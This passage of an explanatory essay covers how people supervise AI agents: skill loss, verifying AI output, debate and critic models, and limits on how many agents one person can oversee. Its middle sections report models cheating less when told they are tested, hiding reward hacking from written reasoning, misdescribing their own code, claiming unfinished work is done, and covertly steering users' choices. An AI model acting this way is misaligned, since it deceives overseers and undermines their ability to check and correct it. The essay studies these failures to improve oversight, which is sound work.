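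Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. However, the programmers failed to gain new knowledge rather than losing what they had, which is a different problem. The study also covered only one short task with a quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the AI group would catch up after a month of using the library. Within that group, people who asked the assistant for explanations scored better than those who just had it write the code, but they may have been keener to learn, since participants chose how to use it.

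Engineers at Anthropic have noticed similar effects in their own work. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Some worried that they were losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". A security engineer said that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", as a talented junior engineer might, and that it took experience to see what was wrong with it. These are self-reports from people who build the product, and their answers weren't anonymous, so they are better evidence of what engineers worry about than of how much skill they have lost.

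### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use research of this kind to argue for a stronger conclusion, that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them.

An agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than its user can read them, so she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent does most of the problem-solving, she also gets less practice at weighing evidence and finding faults. This makes her worse at judging the agent's work, so she relies more on shortcuts and gets even less practice.

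Mitchell and colleagues add that this could affect the agents too. Companies often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI models, and a tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the company counts that approval as a success, training will favour such summaries, and the next model will make careful checking even less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a company measures whether users approved an action but not whether they examined it.

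They doubt that people will adapt to agents the way people adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust.

This is a position paper with no new experiment, and it presents the training loop only as a possibility. Much of the evidence it cites, such as initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, is about people who used AI to do their work rather than people who spent their time checking it. Careful checking might build skill, since a programmer who works out why an agent's code is wrong is practicing debugging.

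The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when they let a machine do the work without engaging closely with it. But close engagement uses up much of the time an agent saves. A user who approves nearly every permission prompt gets hardly any practice at debugging.

### Which skills does a supervisor have to keep?

Some skills can be lost without danger. Early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand, but most programmers today don't know how because the programming language does it for them. Several engineers Anthropic interviewed saw AI as another such step. One admitted his skills were fading but said they "could come back if they ever needed to". Another had lost only less important skills, such as making charts.

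A supervisor can safely let a skill lapse if she will never need it to judge the machine's work or to take over. Programmers can mostly let memory management lapse, because the software that handles it is extremely reliable and does the same thing every time. Coding agents are much less predictable, so a programmer who can no longer read code has lost a skill she still needs. Whether she can recover a skill in time also depends on how soon she needs it. The co-pilots of Flight 447 had four minutes to regain control of the plane, while a programmer may be able to relearn a language in a fortnight.

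People can keep the skills they would need at short notice by practising them. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is too risky. After the crash of Flight 447, the BEA recommended that pilots regularly practise flying by hand, including recovering from a stall at high altitude. Some engineers at Anthropic occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay sharp, even when they know it could do the job. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to make such practice routine.

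Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that highly skilled people need less constant contact with a task and recover their grasp of it faster after an interruption. If so, practice helps with both parts of the out-of-the-loop problem. They recommend realistic scenarios, feedback afterwards and enough time to build expertise, because repeating a drill mainly improves performance on that drill. Hollnagel and Dekker extend Bainbridge's idea of irony to training itself. The Patriot crews are an example, since their training had taught them to trust the system. Bainbridge also recognised that nobody can program a simulator with an unforeseen fault. Designers most want a person in reserve for those faults.

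The supervisor's speed matters much less if the machine can stop safely or someone can undo what it did. Toyoda's loom stopped when a thread broke, and the worker could then take a minute to find the broken end. Programmers have a similar advantage when they use version control, software that keeps earlier versions of their code. If an agent breaks a web page, its user can restore yesterday's version and spend the afternoon finding out what happened. She can read the documentation, ask a colleague or relearn something she has forgotten. Pilots in a stalled aircraft don't have that time, and a Patriot crew that holds fire may die if the incoming missile is real.

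This is probably the best reply to Bainbridge where it applies, which includes much of what coding agents do. It still depends on somebody noticing the error before it causes lasting harm, and knowing enough to find the change that caused it. Agents can also do things that no one can reverse, such as sending private data to a stranger. If a faulty version of a page leaks card numbers, restoring last week's code will fix the page but won't retrieve the numbers.

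## Can people check AI work that they could not have done themselves?

Somebody has to notice that today's version of a web page is wrong before a programmer can restore yesterday's. The dairy operator can notice a fault by reading a thermometer, because she chose the target temperature. Someone who asks an AI model to redesign a database or analyse a market has no such number to compare the result with, and she may have asked because she couldn't do the work herself.

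### How an AI model differs from a pump

Engineers who design a heater's controller can write down in advance what it should do at every temperature, but a request to an AI model is usually only a few sentences long, and two quite different results could both satisfy it. The user may not work out what she wanted until she reads the result.

A dial shows when a pump delivers too much or too little milk, but a model's report can be wrong in any sentence, and the wrong sentences read as smoothly as the right ones. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of a literature review, where the researcher needs to check whether the cited papers support the claims and whether the system overlooked conflicting evidence. She can check the claims by opening the papers, but to notice an omission she has to know of a paper that the review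 doesn't mention.

AI models may also fail in unfamiliar ways. A manager can usually assume that an employee who handles the hard parts of a job will manage the easy parts, but a model that can prove a difficult theorem may still describe its own code wrongly. Unlike a pump, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts without that statement and 53% with it. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on a single task. If they hold more widely, a model's good record under inspection is weaker evidence of how it will behave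 when nobody is checking.

Companies also train models partly on people's approval, and Mitchell and colleagues' worry about this applies even when the raters aren't tired. If raters always notice bad arithmetic but rarely notice a missing warning, training will remove most of the bad arithmetic and leave the missing warnings. The error rate p falls, but the catch rate d falls too, because people miss most of the errors that remain.

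The evidence on whether training teaches models to please whoever grades them is mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a test by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which used versions of a model from different stages of training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else, then tracked whose wishes it followed. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training followed the grader more. vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. In both cases the training used tasks that a computer can mark, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on human approval.

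How much these differences matter depends on the work. A computer can check some of it completely, and a person with enough time can check much of the rest. But some questions have no agreed right answer.

### A proof that a computer can check

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had found a complete proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, but in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that he had not yet understood the proof and was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believed the proof anyway, because human experts had gone through it and it came with a certificate from Lean.

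Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026). A proof in Lean is broken into steps small enough for the program to check mechanically that each follows from what came before. Checking a proof this way doesn't require the ability needed to find it, and Lean's accuracy doesn't decline after half an hour, as that of Mackworth's observers did. Lean catches close to 100% of errors of reasoning, however rare they become.

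A person still has to check that the formal statement says what the mathematicians meant. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the statement by describing a dial wired to on-off switches. The dial's reading always stays between 0 and 1. Any set of up to k switches may contribute a fixed amount, which can be negative, but only while every switch in that set is on. With four switches, for example, the reading might be

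0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

where each x is 1 if that switch is on and 0 if it is off. The influence of a switch is the change in the reading when someone flips it, squared and averaged over all settings of the switches. Flipping switch 4 always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Switch 3 has an influence of 0.01. Switch 1 changes the reading by 0.2, but only when switch 2 is on, so its influence is 0.02.

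Let v be the variance of the reading, a measure of how much it varies across settings. Under the conjecture, some switch has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/k, however many switches there are. In the application to quantum computing, the switches are the bits of an input and the reading is the probability that a quantum computer answers yes. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

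Suppose the formal statement had left out "however many switches there are" and let the minimum influence shrink as the number of switches, n, grows. The statement would then follow from an old and easy result, that some switch always has an influence of at least v/n, and Lean would still accept the proof. But with a billion switches the guaranteed influence would be almost zero, and we would learn little about quantum computers from the theorem. Only someone who knew what the conjecture was for would notice the problem.

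At least this check is short, because a person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. That saves a lot of reading for the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove in the same month. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading them at one line per second without sleeping would take about 200 days.

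People also can't learn from a certificate what a theorem means in practice. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson pointed out that the proof rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist.

Many AI results in mathematics don't have a certificate. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, and that only some had certificates. At that point, people had understood almost none of the proofs. One proof settled a problem that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for years. After looking at it, she wrote, "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." That proof had a certificate, so its correctness was not in doubt even though it was hard to read. When a result has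 no certificate, somebody has to read the proof to check it.

### Work that a person can check, given time

Lean can check software too, but only against an exact statement of what the program should do, and most programs don't have one. Programmers mostly run tests instead, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. A test of a delete button may confirm that the chosen item disappears without checking that other users' items are still there.

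A person can often check results that she couldn't have produced. When Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, it found that knowing the subject helped people use the agent more effectively, while coding proficiency did not. People who knew the subject succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. For example, a pharmacist who can't program will notice if a dosage calculator recommends an adult dose for a baby. But she won't notice if the calculator stores patients' names where anyone can read them, because nothing on her screen looks wrong.

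Work is harder to check when the method matters as much as the result. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a major US company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less. The participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may simply have delegated more. Either way, an employer who judged them only by how much they completed would have favoured those more likely to produce invalid solutions.

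People can also hand in AI work that they don't understand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's trial with the Python library, participants who had the AI write the code scored below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher. The low scorers were in a poor position to review code that uses the library.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

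A supervisor can check the arithmetic and code in a data analysis, but she also has to make choices that competent people disagree about. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts still make those choices themselves when they work with an AI agent.

The researchers gave 50 analysts data about an invented farming cooperative. All of them had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with working out what causes what. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to roll it out to everyone or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth keeping, but the board hadn't said what it meant by productivity. Each analyst spent about an hour on the problem with Claude Code. Turner (2026),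 in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four choices they faced before making a recommendation:

| Choice | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much each group changed over time | Compare the groups' levels, with statistical adjustments |
| Which farms to assess | Those that enrolled | The full membership |
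| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to take it from one side of the board's threshold to the other.

A separate coin flip, which the analysts didn't know about, decided which option the agent would favour for each of the four choices and for the recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

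On the four analytical choices, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip had decided which option that was, so they would have chosen it about 50% of the time if the agent had had no influence.

Many analysts may not have had an opinion of their own. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, which was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them.

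The effect on the final recommendation was weaker and uncertain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent leaned towards it, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. With only one recommendation from each of 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It could also have missed an indirect one. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reviewed only the recommendation would therefore have been too late to stop the agent from influencing the choices behind it.

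The researchers then asked the analysts to justify their choices. In their answers, 77% repeated arguments the AI agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People gave similarly incomplete accounts before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered listing prices, and the changes swayed experienced estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted being influenced, but the estate agents largely denied it.

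The 15% is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because someone who justifies a statistical method is expected to give reasons for it but needn't say who first thought of those reasons. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it. Either way, a reader of the analysts' reports could not have told how much of the judgment was the analysts' own.

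### Was it a mistake to follow the agent?

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error and there was no catch rate to measure. When either choice is reasonable, following a competent colleague is often a sensible way to save time. The agent may also have improved the parts of the work that do have right answers. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. However, only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The comparison is therefore between about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50, and people were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

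A real agent doesn't pick a side at random. When the researchers ran it without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If a board hires a second analyst for an independent opinion and both analysts use the same model, the board may get that model's preferences twice and take the agreement as confirmation. Cornelißen points out that reviewers who check only for errors won't find the shared preference, because neither analysis contains an error.

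An ordinary agent would probably influence people less than the one in this trial, which had hidden instructions to argue for a side. The trial covered a single task with made-up data. The analysts were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, but only after the first 17 participants had started. They found no reliable sign that experience, education or distrust of AI protected people, though 50 participants are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

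Another experiment tested AI advisers that secretly promoted worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the study, in which Sahand Sabour and colleagues asked 233 people about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three inferior ones. The advisers with a hidden aim shifted people's preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. About 76% to 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful, compared with 87% to 97.5% for a neutral adviser. A firm would therefore learn little about the quality of an AI system's advice by asking staff whether they found it helpful.

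### Can the model's own account be trusted?

A supervisor who can't judge the work directly might ask the model how it did the work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the supervisor can read it. But Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that this reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer.

In October 2026, Google published evidence that training can make a model's written reasoning less informative (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). In one small training run, separate from any model that Google released, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Reward hacking means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

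Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see what a supervisor would have made of this, suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. She would have read about 89 of them in its reasoning at first and about 80 later. If she relied on the reasoning, she would conclude that the model was improving, although the unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 11 to 46. (Google measured signs of shortcuts, so these counts are only an illustration.)

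In a comparable run whose training signal did not cover the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts in the first run, and that written reasoning is worth reading as long as nobody trains the model to make it look good. Even in that run, the model initially mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

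A model can also misdescribe finished work. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of tasks, automatic graders marked some of its solutions as cheating. The model's descriptions sounded so honest that peralice first suspected bugs in the graders. A closer look at the code showed that the graders were right. The model had reported slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. Someone who read only the description would have approved the solution.

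Cheating on tests of this kind seems to be getting rarer. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on those tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5, so a supervisor still has to check its descriptions of its own work.

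### Using a second model to find the faults

The supervisor can ask a second model for a critique, a list of specific faults in the work, and then check whether each one is real. This helps because confirming a fault is often much easier than finding it. Suppose an agent writes 900 lines of code, and one item in the critique is that line 412 deletes the old records before line 430 checks that the backup worked. The supervisor might never have spotted this herself, but she can confirm it in a minute.

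In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI tested whether AI critics could help people find bugs in code. The critic models caught more bugs than human contractors who reviewed the code, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was rejecting false alarms.

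The supervisor may not be able to tell whether a critique is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a remedy in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models take opposite sides of a question. Each makes its case, then attacks the weakest point in the other's. They continue until the dispute comes down to something small enough for a person to judge, such as whether a certain sentence appears in a contract. The person picks a winner, and the developers train the models to win. The hope is that lying is a losing strategy, because a false argument must contain a false step and the opponent can win by pointing it out.

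In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they hadn't read. People chose the correct answer from two options 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading a debate between two models that had the text. The debaters could quote passages, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. This was a favourable case, since the judges lacked only the text and could easily have understood it. A person judging a dispute about quantum complexity may not understand the decisive step even when a debater points to it.

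Debate has also helped people judge claims they already had opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Those who read two models arguing opposite sides were about 10% more accurate than those who consulted a single AI adviser.

The analysts with the farming data had only one adviser, which rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. An analyst who had read both arguments would at least know that she was making a choice, though neither approach would produce a right answer where none exists. The trial didn't test either approach, so nobody knows how far the 86% would have fallen.

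### What if the helper makes the same mistake?

The main doubt about all these methods is that the helper may share the AI's errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, a critic catches 80% of them, and a person catches half of what the critic misses. If their misses are unrelated, the critic leaves 20 mistakes and the person leaves 10. But suppose half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the critic shares. The critic catches none of those and 40 of the other 50, which leaves 60 for the person, who misses 30. The team now misses three times as many mistakes, even though the critic's list looks as thorough as before.

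Different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree about a third of the time. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so a second company's model may be less independent than a second person would be. In a debate, if both models make the same error, neither will dispute it, and the judge will not learn that it was open to question.

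The person may also check less carefully because a critic has already checked the work, just as the operators in Muir and Moray's dairy monitored a pump less when they trusted it. If she then catches only a fifth of the 60 mistakes the critic misses, 48 get through.

A supervisor can reduce the overlap by using checks that work differently from the model. Lean checks proofs by applying fixed logical rules, so it doesn't reproduce a model's misconceptions about quantum computing. Running a program and comparing its output with known results has a similar advantage. However, coding agents often write the tests as well as the code, and an agent that has misunderstood the request can build the same misunderstanding into a test, so that the faulty code passes.

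## How many machines or AI agents can one person supervise?

Even a supervisor who knows how to check an agent's work needs time to do it, and she has to divide that time among all the agents she runs. Roboticists at Brigham Young University studied the same problem in the early 2000s, when robots could work alone long enough to leave their operators with spare time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long she then needs to get it working well again.

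Suppose a machine works well unattended for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 4. While the first machine runs by itself, the supervisor can attend to five others for 4 minutes each, and then the first one needs her again. So she can run six:

NT/IT + 1 = 20/4 + 1 = 6

Researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise the fan-out. One worker could run 40 of Toyoda's self-stopping looms, for example, if mending a thread took a minute and each loom ran for 39 minutes between breaks. A car has a fan-out of about one, because the driver has to steer almost all the time it is moving. *FleetScape* (2026) used a version of this calculation to choose fleet sizes of 5, 10 and 15 drones for an experiment.

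Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea by having people race each other for prize money to find ten targets in a maze, each using 18 simulated robots. The simplest kind of robot stopped at any obstacle, the second kind bounced off and kept trying, and the third planned a path round the obstacles near it. On average, people kept 1.5 of the simplest robots moving at once, 2.9 of the second kind and 5.1 of the third. In a maze with fewer obstacles, they kept 9.1 of the third kind moving, so fan-out depends on the task as well as the machine.

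The number of machines one person can supervise also depends on trust. Olsen and Wood initially measured neglect time by timing how long robots made progress when left alone, but in practice people left them alone for much less time. People redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and often gave it only short trips because they didn't trust it with long ones.

Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into deciding which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two steps probably take longer with more robots, which can lengthen each intervention.

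### Longer runs and longer reviews

The formula seems to allow one person to supervise many coding agents, because they now work alone for long periods. According to *Running auto mode in production*, a post on the Claude blog (Vorwerck, 2026), Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. If the neglect time in the example rose ninefold to 180 minutes and each intervention still took 4 minutes, one person could supervise 46 agents.

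But an intervention includes reviewing what the agent has done. If three hours of work takes nine times as long to review as 20 minutes of work, IT rises to 36 minutes and the fan-out is still six. If the review takes a fixed share r of the time the agent worked, the fan-out is 1/r + 1 however long the agent runs. The fan-out may even fall as runs get longer, because a misunderstanding in the first ten minutes can affect everything the agent builds on it. If reviewing the three hours of work took 45 minutes, the supervisor could manage only five agents.

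The time between interruptions is also a poor measure of neglect time. Olsen and Wood's simulated robots visibly stopped when they were stuck, but a coding agent may make a mistake and keep working. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to review code they hadn't written, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents.

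A supervisor who read everything an agent wrote could supervise little more than one agent. *ParallelPilot* (2026) cites estimates that a single request to Claude produces about 12 actions and 3,200 words, and that AI coding assistants generate text five to seven times faster than people can read it. Reading all of it would make IT five to seven times as long as NT, for a fan-out of about 1.2. This calculation ignores the time an agent spends waiting for tests and other programs to run. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, so he presumably doesn't read everything.

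### When two machines need help at once

The formula assumes that the machines need help one after another. In practice, two will sometimes need it at the same time, and one has to wait. The table shows results from a standard queueing model in which the times vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and 4 minutes.

| Machines | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before she starts to help | Machines working at any moment |
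|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.7 minutes | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.6 |
| 10 | 98% | 16.7 minutes | 4.9 |

With six machines, the supervisor is free for almost a fifth of the time, yet a machine that needs intervention waits nearly six minutes for her. Adding more machines soon becomes almost useless. She can complete at most 15 interventions an hour, and each one keeps a machine working for 20 minutes, so no more than five machines can be working on average, however many she supervises. Olsen and Wood call this limit the fan-out plateau, and note that extra robots may do harm if they still need attention.

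A real supervisor also has to notice that a machine needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. Most of the time the drones spent waiting, 63% in an easy scenario and 72% in a hard one, came from problems the operator hadn't noticed. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

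NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each machine in the example waits 4 minutes, the fan-out drops from 6 to 3.5. In the experiment, including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave.

The 36% was for the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. These operators were on the loop and still missed problems. In another version, the software flagged upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

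A sensible limit is therefore lower than the one the formula gives. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The supervisor in the table passes that point at about five machines. In a simulation of several operators sharing robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

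How much a wait matters depends on what the machine does in the meantime. A drone that needs a new route may fly into enemy fire, but a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question stays idle. The dangerous wait for a coding agent is the kind Cummings and Mitchell found most common, where something has gone wrong and nobody has noticed.

### Six agent hours for every human hour

Anthropic's staff are an extreme case of people supervising many agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour employees did. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation. Neither figure includes agents that run entirely on their own, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

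The example above also gives six, but that is a coincidence. A ratio of hours measures how much the agents worked, and a person can leave six agents running without adequately supervising any of them.

Other figures from the study suggest that people can't keep up. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. This alone doesn't show that employees were overloaded, since an agent also waits while its user is in a meeting. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

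Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week. Hochstein gives the breakdown by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2% of the text.

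People don't need to read everything an agent writes, since much of it is working notes that don't matter once the task is done. But someone has to decide which 2% to read, and an unread note may contain the only sign that the agent misunderstood the task.

According to the Korean summary, employees deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people, which is some evidence that quality hasn't suffered. However, reversals reflect only the errors that somebody noticed, as did the clerk's corrections to the invoices. Anthropic also has an interest in the subject because it sells the agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, when the company was expected to list its shares.

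### Meta-work

Employees have responded by spending more time managing their agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". This includes building tools that show what the agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents that pass work to one another. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, and Hochstein puts it at 29% for the infrastructure group. Some employees write performance reviews of agents, and others have one agent review another's output or sort requests from the rest.

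A supervisor has to sort requests partly because agents are bad at indicating which ones are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who say "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" in the same tone as a child with a bleeding finger. The supervisor has to read every request to find the serious one. In Olsen and Wood's terms, she spends her interaction time deciding which machine to help.

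Developers outside Anthropic do something similar. Park and colleagues found that developers delegated reviewing to other agents more than any other part of supervision. Some ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a reviewer told to look for everything tended to give generic advice. One developer said that a change had already been checked for obvious mistakes before human review.

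This arrangement can catch far more errors than a person working alone. Suppose agents produce 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and the supervisor has time to check 500 and catches 90% of the errors she sees. If she picks the 500 at random, they will contain about 10 errors and she will catch 9. If a sorting agent picks 500 that include 70% of the errors, she will see 140 and catch 126. Of the 74 errors that remain, the sorting agent never sent her 60. The overall catch rate d therefore depends mostly on the sorting agent, so someone has to measure how well it finds errors.

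### When agents depend on one another

The fan-out formula also requires the machines to be independent. Crandall and colleagues assume that one robot's performance doesn't depend on another's, but AI agents often use each other's output. Suppose one agent puts a decimal point in the wrong place when it updates a shop's price list. The agents that take orders, send invoices and answer complaints all use the list, so they all make mistakes at once. In the queueing model, requests arrive at random and the supervisor can catch up during quiet spells. Here, she may get dozens of alerts within a minute, and the agents may have sent hundreds of wrong invoices before she finishes reading the first alert.

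In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include this problem among the failures that concern them, and describe it as "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene". Their report is an analytical framework, so it gives reasons to expect such failures but doesn't measure how often they happen.

The work of supervision can also grow faster than the number of agents. If any two agents can exchange work, six agents form 15 pairs in which a misunderstanding could occur, and twenty form 190. The supervisor may also lack the power to stop a misunderstanding she finds. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. The shop's supervisor can switch off her own ordering agent, but not the supplier's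 agent that has already accepted the order.

### Checking a sample

Long before AI, factories produced more than anyone could inspect. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed a method for inspecting telephone equipment that is now known as acceptance sampling. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch. If the sample contains no more than a set number of defects, the factory accepts the whole batch. Otherwise, inspectors check every item and replace the defective ones.

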